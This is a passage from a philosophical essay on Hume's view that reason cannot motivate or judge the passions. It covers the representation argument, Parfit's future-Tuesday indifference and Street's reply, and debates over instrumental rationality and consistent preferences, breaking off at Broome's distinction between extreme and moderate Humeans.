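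Rachel Cohon, in *Hume's Morality* (2008), takes "reason" to mean the process of reasoning. *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"* (2008), Radcliffe's comments on the book, summarises her view as the claim that reason alone does not motivate but both beliefs and passions do. For Cohon, reasoning is the activity of comparing perceptions, and it can produce only a livelier idea. A smoker's reasoning ends when he believes that he may get cancer, and it is the belief that then frightens him, not the reasoning. Cohon compares this with a typed manuscript that falls off a desk and makes a loud noise, which the typing did not produce.

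I don't think the comparison helps her. The manuscript makes a noise because it is heavy, and would make the same noise if its pages were blank. The smoker's belief frightens him because of what it is about and how lively it is, and his reasoning is responsible for both. His case is more like lighting a fuse, where nobody would say that the person who lit it had no part in the explosion.

On the third reading, Hume's claim is about the faculty of reason. Radcliffe attributes this reading to David Owen, and a review of *Hume on Motivation and Virtue* defends a version close to Cohon's. On this version, reason is the capacity to form beliefs by demonstrative and probable reasoning, and exercising it never ends in a new passion, though the beliefs it forms may then cause one. The smoker uses reason to form his beliefs about cancer, but his fear depends on a separate capacity to be affected by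 the thought of pain. A being with the same reason but without this capacity could accept everything the doctor said and feel no fear.

The reviewer uses this reading to criticise another of Pigden's proposals, that Hume means only that beliefs derived from reason are inert, while some other beliefs may motivate. The smoker is a counterexample, because he got his belief from causal reasoning, and Hume says in *Of the influence of belief* that such beliefs move people if they are lively enough.

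Radcliffe objects to reading "reason" as either a process or a faculty. She argues that when Hume says reason *alone* does not motivate, he implies that reason can help to motivate. She thinks it can help only in the form of beliefs, so Hume would be using the word in two senses if "reason alone" meant the process or the faculty. This objection does not seem decisive, because a faculty could contribute to an action by supplying a belief, just as a bakery contributes to a breakfast by supplying the bread, without any change in the meaning of "faculty" or "bakery".

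The faculty reading seems to me the best way to reconcile the two passages, but it makes Hume's conclusion less dramatic. The smoker reasoned about his health, his reasoning led to a fear, and the fear overcame his craving. Many people would call that a victory of reason over passion. Hume can insist that the fear stopped him, and that a man who could not care about pain or death would have gone on smoking. A rationalist who thinks that moral truths move every rational being still has to answer this. But many modern followers of Hume accept a stronger claim, that no belief ever produces a desire without the help of an earlier desire.

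### The "slave of the passions"

Hume concludes from the opposition step that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions. His argument still allows reason to find the means to people's ends, extend their desires to new objects and remove passions that rest on mistakes. Reason can therefore have considerable power over the passions, although it cannot supply a purpose by itself. Peter Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), says that readers commonly misread Hume's sentence as meaning that reason is completely impotent.

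The words "and ought only to be" are harder to explain. If reason can only serve the passions, adding that it ought to serve them seems pointless. Mattey suggests that Hume is telling people how they ought to regard reason. The end of the sentence gives this some support, since Hume says that reason "can never pretend to any other office", and in his day "pretend" often meant "lay claim". He may be saying that philosophers should stop claiming an authority for reason that it does not have. This would also answer the common view, reported at the opening of his section, that every rational creature ought to regulate its actions by reason.

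Hume may also mean the "ought" as a value judgement, and think that people live better when their reason serves their passions. But none of the nine steps is about how people ought to live, so he would need another argument for this. In Book 3 he complains about writers who pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how they got there.

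## Can a passion agree or disagree with reason?

Hume argues that a passion cannot agree or disagree with reason, because it does not represent anything, and only something that represents can be true or false. He admits that his view of reason as the slave of the passions "may appear somewhat extraordinary", and offers this argument, the representation argument, to confirm it.

### The argument in Book 2

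The first version takes up one short paragraph (Treatise 2.3.3.5). With a definition of reason supplied from Book 3, it goes like this:

1. Reason discovers truth and falsehood.
2. Truth is the agreement of an idea with what it represents, and falsehood is their disagreement.
3. A passion is an "original existence". It does not copy anything, so it does not represent anything.
4. So a passion is neither true nor false.
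5. So a passion can neither conform to reason nor contradict it.

Suppose the woman with the umbrella believes it is raining. Her belief represents the weather, so she can look out of the window and find that she is wrong. Her dislike of rain does not represent anything, so she has nothing to check it against. Reason applies to false claims as well as true ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the claim that a triangle's angles add up to 200 degrees, which disagrees with the idea of a triangle.

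In the representation argument, Hume uses "original" as the opposite of "copy", in the sense that a sitter is the original of a portrait. In his discussion of gout, an original impression is one that no thought comes before. A passion can arise from a thought and still be original in the sense that it is not a copy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument, unlike the inertness argument, is not empirical and does not mention impulses or forces. This looks like an advantage, because a counterexample to the inertness argument would not show that passions are true or false.

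Steps 1 to 5 of the representation argument support only the claim that a passion cannot contradict reason. Two things can still oppose each other without contradiction, as when a headache stops a student from finishing a geometry proof. Hume treats opposition and contradiction as the same when he writes that a passion cannot be "oppos'd by, or be contradictory to truth and reason". Two paragraphs later, he concludes that reason and passion can never "dispute for the government of the will and actions", which the argument does not establish.

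### What Book 3 adds

Hume repeats the argument in Treatise 3.1.1.9–10, promising to make it "still more conclusive". He now begins from his definition of reason and extends the argument from passions to volitions and actions. He says that all three are "compleat in themselves" and imply "no reference to other passions, volitions, and actions", and he no longer mentions copies.

That last phrase is odd, because the belief that it is raining is true or false even though it does not refer to any passion, volition or action. Hume presumably means that passions, volitions and actions do not refer to anything.

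Hume can easily include volitions, because he defines the will as an impression. Actions are harder to include, because some seem to represent things. If someone asks a woman whether it is raining and she nods, her nod seems to represent the weather, and if the sky is clear, it misleads the person who asked. Hume could answer that the nod only expresses a judgement, and that the judgement, not the nod, is false.

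Hume draws two conclusions. The first, which he uses against the moral rationalists, is that actions do not get their merit from conforming to reason. The second is that reason "can never immediately prevent or produce any action by contradicting or approving of it". The word "immediately" matters because he accepts that a judgement can be the "mediate cause" of an action, by prompting or directing a passion. So the smoker who threw away his cigarettes because the doctor's evidence frightened him is not a counterexample.

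### From contradiction to causation

Read literally, Hume's conclusion about causes is safe but establishes very little. If reason cannot contradict an action, it obviously cannot prevent one by contradicting it, but it might still prevent one in some other way. To show that reason is "wholly inactive", Hume needs a further premise, that reason produces or prevents things only by finding them true or false.

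The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why someone might accept this premise. Reason can create or destroy an opinion by showing that it is true or false. For example, a woman who thinks the bank closes at five gives up that opinion when she reads on the door that it closes at four. If reason could create or destroy things only in this way, it could not create or destroy a passion, which is neither true nor false.

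Hume does not argue for the premise. He comes closest when he defines reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, but what reason can discover does not settle what its discoveries can cause. A smoke detector detects only smoke, yet it can start a sprinkler. Hume cannot easily deny this point, because he holds that anything may produce anything.

He could reply that the detector starts the sprinkler only because someone has wired them together, and that the wiring is not part of detecting smoke. Similarly, whatever leads from discovering a truth to acting on it would belong to some other part of the mind. This reply fits the reading on which "reason alone" means the faculty of reason, and it makes the premise true, but only by limiting reason to discovery from the start. A rationalist who thinks that reason also includes whatever leads from discovery to action has not agreed to that limit,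 and the point about copying does not settle the disagreement.

If Hume is to be consistent, the argument also cannot show that beliefs never motivate people. Cohon and Owen (1997), in *Hume on representation, reason and motivation*, read the argument in light of *Of the influence of belief*, where they take Hume to say that at least some beliefs do motivate.

### Anger at someone about something

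Critics have mostly attacked step 3. Suppose a woman is angry with her brother for selling their mother's piano. Her anger is directed at him and is about something he did. Yet Hume says that when he is angry he has no more "reference to any other object" than when he is thirsty, sick or "more than five foot high". A person's height is not about anything. Cottrell (2021) notes in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works* that thirst is a poor example even for Hume's purposes, because it arguably refers to a drink that would quench it.

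In *The Simple Duality*, Qu quotes some of the harshest verdicts on this passage. Annette Baier called it "one very silly paragraph", Terence Penelhum found it "wildly implausible", and Robert Fogelin described it as a "disaster". Baier complained that it contradicts the rest of Hume's theory of the passions. Elsewhere in Book 2, he says that the object of pride is oneself and the object of love or hatred is another person.

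Cohon and Owen answer that Hume has a narrow notion of representation, on which only ideas represent and impressions do not. Passions are impressions, so he would be saying of anger only what he would say of any impression, that it does not stand for something else as a copy stands for its original. He could still accept that the woman is angry with her brother. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002) makes the related point that Hume never says passions contain no ideas to give them their objects. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Hume's representation argument against rationalism*, agrees with Cohon and Owen that Hume's case is stronger than it seems, but disagrees about why.

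In *Hume's naturalistic theory of representation*, Garrett instead reads Hume as holding that all perceptions except passions can represent. Hume does mention an impression "which represents extension". If Garrett is right, the fact that anger is an impression does not explain why it fails to represent, and Hume would need a separate reason for treating passions differently from sights and sounds.

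### How a passion can have an object

The usual explanation is that a passion gets its object from an idea connected with it. Cottrell describes a version in which the connection is causal. A man is afraid of a dog because an idea of the dog causes his fear. In pride, the feeling comes first and then turns a person's attention to the idea of himself. In both cases only the idea represents the object, so the woman's anger could not be false even if her belief that her brother sold the piano were.

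Qu thinks this makes the connection too loose. If pride and the idea of oneself were linked only as cause and effect, pride could have had an object other than the self, which Hume calls "absolutely impossible." Qu therefore treats having an object as part of the passion itself. But Qu denies that passions represent, because Hume thinks a representation must both resemble what it represents and derive from it. The woman's anger is directed at her brother, but it does not resemble him. Baier's contradiction disappears on either account.

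Hume's theory of sympathy raises a different difficulty for the copying interpretation. According to Hume, when a man sees his friend crying, he forms an idea of grief, and this idea becomes livelier until it turns into grief. The idea was a copy of grief he had felt before, so his new grief looks like a copy too. If every copy represents its original, his new grief represents something, and step 3 is false.

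Hume might say that an idea stops being a copy when another perception makes it livelier. Cottrell replies that Hume also explains beliefs about the future as ideas enlivened by other perceptions. When someone sees a flame and expects heat, the sight of the flame enlivens an idea of heat that copies heat felt in the past. That belief must still represent heat, or it could not be true. Cottrell concludes that Hume cannot consistently explain representation by copying in the *Treatise*. By the time of the moral *Enquiry*, Hume had stopped explaining sympathy by enlivened ideas.

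This is a serious problem for Hume's explanation of why passions are neither true nor false, but a much smaller problem for the claim that they are neither. Nobody would call the man's grief true because it resembles the grief he felt last year.

Another drawback of the narrow notion of representation is that it makes step 2 harder to accept, though it makes step 3 easier. An opponent can agree that anger is not a copy of anything but deny that a state of mind must be a copy to get something right or wrong. If the brother never sold the piano, his sister's anger at him seems to be a mistake of some kind, whether or not it copies anything.

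### Unreasonable fears

The argument may also prove too much, since people often call fears unreasonable. Suppose a woman runs from a grass snake that she mistakes for an adder. Hume allows that a passion resting on a false judgement may loosely be called unreasonable, but he insists that, properly speaking, only the judgement is. This account fits her case well, because her mistake is about the snake and she will probably calm down when someone corrects it.

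It works less well for a man who stands on the glass floor of a tower, knows that it would hold a lorry, and is terrified. His fear does not rest on a false belief. If his fear makes the floor seem dangerous to him, then the fear itself seems to contain something false, and step 3 is wrong. If his fear contains nothing false but is still unreasonable, then step 5 does not follow from step 4.

Hume can avoid both results by denying that the man's fear is contrary to reason. He could say that people call it irrational because it is useless and unpleasant, but a toothache is both of these and nobody calls it irrational. A better answer is that fear normally fades when people stop believing they are in danger, and that people call a fear irrational when it fails to fade in this way. This explains why toothaches are different, but it also means that people judge a fear by whether it fits what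 they have reason to believe, which is very close to what Hume says they cannot do.

### Intentions and degrees of confidence

Intentions raise a similar doubt. Suppose a woman intends to spend all of Friday night in Edinburgh and also intends to spend it in London, although she knows she can't do both. Neither intention is true or false, and she has made no factual mistake, yet it seems irrational to have both intentions.

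Hume might reply that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, so the woman has contradictory beliefs. The fault would then be in her judgement, as he wants. But people often intend things they doubt they will manage, as when a smoker intends to give up but thinks he will probably fail. If intending to do something doesn't require believing that one will do it, a contradiction between beliefs can't be what is wrong with the woman's two plans.

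Reason also seems to assess how confident we are in a belief, though on Hume's theory this confidence is neither true nor false. Suppose a man is almost certain that a fair coin will land heads, and it does. His opinion was true, but his confidence was unreasonable. For Hume, his confidence is the liveliness of his idea of the coin landing heads, and this liveliness does not represent anything.

Hume could widen step 1 and say that reason assesses whatever helps or hinders the discovery of truth. Reason could then assess overconfidence, but usually not anger. But the woman's plans for Friday do not hinder her from discovering anything, so he would have to call them impractical but not irrational.

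Instead of talking about copying, many modern followers of Hume say that a belief should match the world, whereas the world has to change to match a desire. This is a more plausible reason for thinking that desires are neither true nor false, but it does not show that reason can assess only what is true or false. The woman with two plans for Friday is as much a problem for them as for Hume.

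## Is any preference contrary to reason?

Hume argues that, strictly speaking, no preference is contrary to reason, however cruel or self-destructive. He infers this from the representation argument. If a passion is neither true nor false, only a judgement that accompanies it can conflict with reason.

### Two loose senses of "unreasonable"

Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable in two cases (Treatise 2.3.3.6). In one, the passion rests on a belief in something that does not exist. The woman who ran from a grass snake, for example, feared an adder that was not there. In the other, a person acting on a passion chooses means that will not achieve his end, because he is wrong about causes and effects. A man might take antibiotics in the false belief that they will cure his cold. The mistake is in his belief about the pills, not in his wish to be rid of the cold.

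Hume gives the example of a man who longs for a fruit because he mistakenly thinks it delicious. The fruit exists, so the example fits the first case only if the "object" that doesn't exist is the pleasant taste. Hume probably means this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first mistake as one about whether a source of pleasure or uneasiness exists.

In both cases Hume's test is whether the belief is false, which is an odd test of unreasonableness. If a hospital telephones the wrong family, a woman might grieve for a husband who is alive. Her grief would rest on a false belief, but she would be right to trust the hospital. And a man who is almost certain that a fair coin will land heads is unreasonable even if it does. A follower of Hume could fix this by replacing "false" with "badly supported". The fault would still lie in the belief, so the rest of Hume's argument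 would be unaffected.

### The three preferences

When a passion involves neither kind of mistake, Hume says, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it." He says that a person does not go against reason by preferring "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger, by choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease, or by preferring his own lesser good to his greater.

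The first preference offends against morality and the second against self-interest, so philosophers who think that reason demands either will object to at least one of them. The third is much more ordinary. Hume remarks that people often knowingly act against their interest, and he is careful to write "acknowledg'd lesser good". A man who stays for another drink, knowing that he will be miserable tomorrow, is not overrating the drink. If he were, his preference would rest on a false judgement and people could loosely call it unreasonable.

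Hume says that a trivial good can move someone more than a great one if circumstances favour it, for example because it is close at hand. He finds this no more extraordinary than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because it is well placed. The comparison explains how such a preference could arise, but errors have causes too, so Hume still needs the representation argument to show that the preference is free of error.

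### Blame without error

Hume counts benevolence and the love of life among the instincts of human nature, so a man who preferred the world's destruction to a scratch would be very unusual. Hume's claim that this preference is not contrary to reason does not imply that it would be all right to let the world perish, or that the preference is reasonable. In his view, a preference can neither conflict with reason nor conform to it, so a woman who gladly accepts the scratch is no more reasonable than this man.

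In Hume's theory the condemnation comes from sentiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people disapprove of a character trait when contemplating it without regard to their own interest displeases them. These traits turn out to be harmful or disagreeable to other people or to the person who has them. People could therefore condemn all three preferences. The first belongs to a character that is dangerous to everyone, and the other two are bad for the person who has them, although some people might admire the second.

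This leaves out something critics need. Someone who tells the man that he is making a mistake claims that he fails a standard that applies to him whatever he feels. If she says only that his preference horrifies her, he can agree that it does and still keep it. Hume would reply that proving the man irrational might not change his mind either.

### Parfit and future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objects that reasoning is not concerned only with beliefs, since people also have reasons for acting. A desire may be irrational because it provides no good reason for acting. By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He does not mind if Hume's followers avoid the word, provided they agree that some desires give people no good reason to act.

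On one theory that Parfit discusses, people have most reason to do what would best achieve whatever they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Suppose a man knows the facts and is thinking clearly, but still prefers the world's destruction to a scratched finger. If he owned a Doomsday Machine, the theory implies that it would be rational for him to use it to avoid the scratch.

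A defender might answer that nobody thinking clearly would have this preference. If she makes that true by definition, Parfit says, she must already have decided which desires are irrational. If she means it as a prediction about people, it is hard to know whether it is true, and a complete theory of rationality should still explain what is wrong with the preference.

Parfit accepts much of what Hume says. He doesn't think it irrational to love cold showers or hate the sound of squeaking chalk. He also defends Thomas Nagel's example of a wish that there were parsley on the moon, calling it an excellent whim. He thinks the charge of irrationality is most plausible when someone must undergo one of two pains and prefers the worse. Even then the person might want to do penance or toughen himself, so Parfit constructs a case without any such explanation.

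Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares greatly and equally about his pleasures and pains on every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds what happens to him as much as anyone would. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows which operation will hurt more, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar.

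This man makes neither of the mistakes Hume recognises, but Parfit still concludes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

### Street's reply

The philosopher Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to Parfit, arguing that the man seems irrational mainly because Parfit describes him in so little detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, she distinguishes two ways of filling in the details.

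In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges the operation, and on Tuesday he desperately tries to cancel it. Street says that his earlier and later selves are effectively at war, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. His behavior then starts to look like one agent mistreating another rather than one man being irrational.

In the second, he remains indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history has made him detached from pain every Tuesday, rather as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals. He feels the surgeon's knife but does not suffer from it in the ordinary way. It is therefore hard to see why he should dread it on Monday, and he need not be irrational, though he is very odd.

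The post objects that Indy's preference is not really about Tuesdays. Like anyone, he prefers to have his operations when they will not make him suffer. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain.

The post separates the day from the suffering by giving Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering would come from a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday, so that his detachment never begins. If he chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

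This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. It matters less for Street's first version, which is closer to what Parfit wrote, because the man in that version cares in the normal way during Tuesday. But that version has another weakness, because people often change their minds as an ordeal approaches. When a patient resolves to tear off a plaster in one go and then eases it off slowly, nobody concludes that a second agent has taken over.

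Street could also accept that Indy would choose the suffering on Tuesday but insist that he is not irrational. The subtitle of her paper mentions "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose strange values fit together perfectly. According to a reader's comment under exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), another of her examples is an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor known for his cruelty. The commenter says she asks readers to put aside their intuitions about moral reasons, which may differ from what a person has reason to do overall. If so, her defence is close to Hume's, because Caligula could be wicked without being unreasonable.

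### Does Parfit's verdict rest on more than intuition?

Parfit argues that the only thing in favour of the agony on Tuesday is the day, and that the day is no reason to prefer it. A Humean can accept the first claim and reject the second. If a person's reasons depend on what he cares about, the day is a reason for this man, though not for anyone else. Parfit therefore has to show that the day could not be a reason for anybody.

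Parfit might say that pain feels no different on a Tuesday. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), he considers a similar argument against caring less about pains simply because they are further away in time. He calls it excellent, but points out that pain also hurts just as much when it is someone else's. If only the way a pain feels could matter, it would be irrational to care more about one's own toothache than about a stranger's, and Parfit does not believe that.

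Parfit also describes a patient who wakes up in hospital unable to remember whether he has had his operation. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Most people in his place would hope that they had already had the ten hours of pain, and Parfit thinks most people would not call this irrational, even though the ten hours were no less painful for being past. People therefore think it reasonable to care about more than how a pain feels, so the argument against the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays cannot rest only on the fact that pain feels the same on any day.

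In *Reasons and Persons* Parfit says that the man's concern depends on a "purely positional" property and draws an arbitrary line. He gives two more examples. One man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit thinks both patterns are irrational, although it may be defensible to care somewhat less about what is further off, and it is not irrational to care more about one's own community.

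These examples are persuasive, but the boundary between past and future is positional too, and the patient in the hospital cares greatly whether his pain is past or future. Parfit would have to explain why caring about that boundary is not arbitrary when caring about Tuesday is. He would only be repeating his verdict if he said that it makes sense to care about one and not the other. His later work seems to accept that no further argument is available. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* reports his view that people can see they have a reason to avoid future agony just as they can see that one and one make two. Burnet had appealed to self-evident principles against Hutcheson in much the same way.

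The verdict that the man is irrational rests on intuition, but that does not make it worthless. The intuition does not come merely from finding him strange, because a wish for parsley on the moon is also strange and few people would call it irrational. Hume could say that people sympathise with the man who will be screaming on Tuesday and mistake their distress for a discovery about reason. Even if they do, this would show that they are wrong to call him irrational only if reason judged nothing except truth and falsehood, and Parfit rejects that premise.

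### What the Humean must accept

The Humean has to say that the man who helps only within a mile is not reasoning badly, but she can still dislike his character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thinks that people judge a person's character by sympathising with those who deal with that person. An observer who sympathised with the flooded families this man turns away would disapprove of him.

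A Humean also has to accept people who neglect their own future. Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who cares less about pains that are further in the future, and so often postpones a pain knowing that this will make it much worse. Hume describes in himself a similar preference for whatever good is near, and Parfit quotes him calling it a "natural infirmity" that he may very much regret. A Humean could use that regret to criticise Hume, since he would be acting against something else he wants. But Proximus has no regrets, so she can't criticise him in this way.

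Parfit seems to have become more critical of Proximus. In 1984 he wrote only that caring less about more distant pains was "perhaps defensible", but in *Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995) he said that the greater distance of an ordeal is no reason for postponing it. On self-sacrifice he is closer to Hume. He thinks it can be perfectly rational to choose a painful death to save several strangers, though he does not say this about ruining oneself to spare a stranger slight unease.

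Indifference to future agony is a harder case for the Humean. She might say that the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays fails to treat like cases alike, and that this is a fault in how his desires fit together, not in any one of them. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2021) replies that the man could cure this fault by ceasing to care about agony on any future day, which would make him consistent but hardly more rational.

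Chappell also discusses an answer from the philosopher David Sobel, who suggests that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring that about. When Tuesday comes, the man will want his agony to stop, so he already has a reason to avoid it. This gives the right result about what he should do, but Chappell doubts that it is still a Humean view, because it gives authority to future desires that the man does not care about now.

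Chappell adds that even on Sobel's principle, the wish to escape agony matters only because someone will have it, and an equally strong wish to count blades of grass would matter just as much. This would probably not embarrass Hume, since he thought nobody can give a reason for hating pain.

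## Does reason at least require effective means and consistent preferences?

Many philosophers who agree with Hume that reason cannot judge a person's ends still think it requires people to take effective means to their ends and to have consistent preferences. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, treat both requirements as part of the traditional theory of rational choice.

Instrumentalism is the view that reason requires us to take the means to our ends but does not judge the ends. Philosophers often call this view "Humean", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreters disagree about whether Hume was an instrumentalist or a sceptic about practical reason. Such a sceptic denies that reason places any requirement on action.

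John Broome argues in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that if a person intends an end and believes that some means is necessary to it, rationality requires her to intend the means or give up the end. Suppose a man intends to catch the last ferry and knows he must leave the pub by ten. At ten he stays in his chair, although nothing else tempts him and he still intends to catch the ferry. An instrumentalist thinks he is irrational, while a sceptic thinks he will miss the ferry but is not irrational.

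### Hume's silence about known means

Hume's section on the motives of the will does not discuss anyone like the man in the pub. Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable when we choose "means insufficient for the design'd end", but he adds that we then "deceive ourselves in our judgment of causes and effects". The man has not deceived himself. Hume soon repeats the condition without mentioning deception, and an instrumentalist could take this to cover people who knowingly choose bad means. But Hume's test is still whether a judgement is false, and by this test the man is not being unreasonable.

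Hume may have said nothing about such cases because he thought they did not arise. He says that when he discovers certain actions will not get him what he wants, they "must become indifferent" to him. He also says that desires extend to the causes of their objects. If they always did, nobody would need a rule about taking the means. But both remarks describe what happens in people's minds, not what ought to happen, and Hume knew that people are less orderly than this. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, points to a passage elsewhere in the *Treatise* where Hume thinks that someone already on his way may well still want to make a trip he knows is pointless.

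### The sceptical reading

Millgram argues that Hume denied there is any practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that ends in a desire or intention and not just in a belief. He infers Hume's conclusion from the premises of the inertness argument. We discover means through causal reasoning, so if that argument is valid, it rules out instrumental reasoning too.

Millgram imagines that he wants a persimmon and learns there is one on top of the refrigerator. He has no competing desire, yet he forms no desire to fetch it. On Millgram's reading of Hume, this is not a mistake. Most people's desires do respond to such discoveries, as evolution would lead us to expect, but that is a fact about how people are built, not a rule they are obeying. He adds that instrumentalism fits badly with the image of reason as a slave, because reason would then be ordering its masters, the existing desires, to adopt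 new ones on pain of irrationality.

A defender of the instrumentalist reading could stress that Hume says only that reason *alone* does not motivate, so reasoning that starts from a desire might still lead to an intention. Millgram replies that the desire would then be one of the premises, and that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so Hume would have shown nothing special about reasoning that leads to action. This reply seems too quick. It would be worth showing that a desire must always be among the premises, because Burnet thought that reason could recommend an action that served no existing desire.

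Jean Hampton also rejected the instrumentalist reading in *Does Hume Have an Instrumental Conception of Practical Reason?* (1995), one of two classic papers that Persu examines in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*. Hampton thought that Hume's view of reason defied common sense. She also argued that instrumentalism is harder to defend than its supporters suppose, because the rule that people ought to take the means to their ends is supposed to have the same kind of authority as a moral rule. Someone who rejects moral requirements of reason because that authority is mysterious can't keep the instrumental requirement without explaining its authority.

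An instrumentalist can answer that the rule against contradictory beliefs has this authority too, and few people find that mysterious. Hume could not easily give this answer, because he confines reason to truth and falsehood, and the man in the pub believes nothing false.

Some readers accept that Hume wrote the sceptical passages but doubt that he meant them. Millgram quotes Nicholas Sturgeon, who finds three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise* and says the sceptical one "is not worth taking seriously". Millgram answers that interpreters who credit philosophers only with plausible views will miss the views most worth learning from.

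Millgram also explains why Hume might have found scepticism natural. In the *Treatise*, ideas are like mental pictures, and believing differs from imagining only because the picture is livelier. Desires don't fall on this scale of liveliness, since more evidence makes a belief livelier without turning it into a desire. Millgram concludes that for Hume desires cannot be pictures, and that reasoning, which works only on pictures, cannot end in a desire.

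In the Appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume admitted that he had been wrong to say that ideas of the same object differ only in liveliness. Millgram thinks this is why the arguments for scepticism are missing from the moral *Enquiry*, though Hume may have dropped them because they were hard to read. One argument in the *Enquiry* looks instrumentalist to Millgram, since the man who exercises for his health can give a reason for exercising, though not for hating pain. But this "reason" may only be an explanation of what moves him, like one of Hutcheson's exciting reasons. The sceptical reading fits the *Treatise* better than the instrumentalist one does, but the *Enquiry* is compatible with either.

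### Korsgaard's objection

Most modern followers of Hume want to keep the instrumental requirement, whatever he thought of it. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that they are not entitled to it. She observes that philosophers usually treat the requirement as uncontroversial and ask only whether reason requires anything more, without explaining why it is binding.

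Suppose a woman says that she wants to keep her teeth. She knows that she needs a filling, but she cancels her appointment because she dreads the drill. On a simple Humean theory, people do what they most want to do, and what they most want determines their end. Since she cancelled, her end must have been to avoid the drill, and cancelling was an effective means to it. If she had gone, her end would have been to keep her teeth, and she would again have taken the means to her end. If a person's end is whatever she pursues, she cannot knowingly fail to take the means to it. The rule that people must take the means to their ends then gives no guidance, because nobody can break it, and so it isn't a requirement.

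Korsgaard also criticizes the rationalists because she thinks they cannot explain how the instrumental principle motivates anyone. Following Immanuel Kant, she bases its authority on autonomy, the agent's power to govern herself. On this view, the woman can commit herself to keeping her teeth, and the commitment still binds her when her fear is stronger. Korsgaard concludes that reason can demand effective means only if it also demands that people have certain ends. If she is right, instrumentalism is unstable, because it accepts the requirement about means but rejects any about ends.

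A Humean can reply that "what she most wants" is ambiguous. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* distinguishes a desire's immediate motivational force from its strength as a lasting disposition, and proposes that the first explains what people do while the second determines what it is rational to do. Over the year, the woman's desire to keep her teeth may be stronger than her fear, although the fear has more force on the morning of the appointment. She is then irrational when she acts on her fear, so she can break the rule after all.

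This answers the charge that nobody can violate the requirement, but it does not explain why the woman ought to follow her lasting desires rather than the fear she feels that morning. Hume could say that she will regret cancelling, or that people admire those who stick to their plans. Neither would make cancelling contrary to reason in his strict sense.

Korsgaard's further claim about required ends is harder to accept. Broome's version of the requirement rules out a combination of attitudes, much as logic rules out believing both that the bank is open and that it is closed, so the woman can satisfy it without caring about her teeth. Korsgaard could reply that people can use evidence to decide which of two contradictory beliefs to give up, whereas a Humean has no similar way to decide between giving up an end and taking the means. This difference is real, but it shows only that the requirement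 is undemanding, which an instrumentalist may accept.

### The money pump

Consistency might seem a safer demand, since it concerns how a person's preferences fit together and not what they are for. The usual example is transitivity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, he should prefer A to C. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, illustrates this with John, who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli. Suppose that John nevertheless prefers cannoli to tiramisu, and will pay £1 to swap any dessert for one he prefers. He starts with tiramisu, and a trader makes him three offers:

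1. John pays £1 to swap his tiramisu for cannoli.
2. He pays £1 to swap the cannoli for panna cotta.
3. He pays £1 to swap the panna cotta for tiramisu.

John now has the tiramisu he started with and is £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the trader could repeat the swaps and take more of his money. Each swap satisfied one of John's preferences, but together they left him worse off by his own standards. He also has no stopping point, because whichever dessert he has, he prefers one of the others.

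The pump does not show that everyone with circular preferences will lose money. John may never meet such a trader, or he may foresee the later offers. Suppose he knows that there will be only these three offers, in this order, and that the trader will leave if he refuses one. He can work out that if he accepts the second offer, he will also accept the third and end up with tiramisu, £3 poorer. He would rather keep the cannoli and be only £1 poorer. So he accepts the first offer and refuses the second, and he prefers this result to what he started with. Philosophers have designed pumps that work on people who look ahead, but these need further assumptions about how such people plan.

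Even a successful pump would not persuade the sceptic. Losing £3 is bad for John because he wants the money for something. But we can say that wasting it is contrary to reason only if we already think reason requires people not to defeat their own ends, which the sceptic denies. Someone who accepts that instrumental requirement can therefore use the pump to argue for consistency, but the pump cannot support both requirements at once. It also doesn't show which of his three preferences John should change.

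### Broome's argument

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme from moderate Humeans. Both hold that no single preference is irrational, but only moderate Humeans think some patterns of preferences are, such as circular ones. Broome thinks Hume recognised a constraint linking preferences about means to preferences about ends, while Millgram denies that he did.

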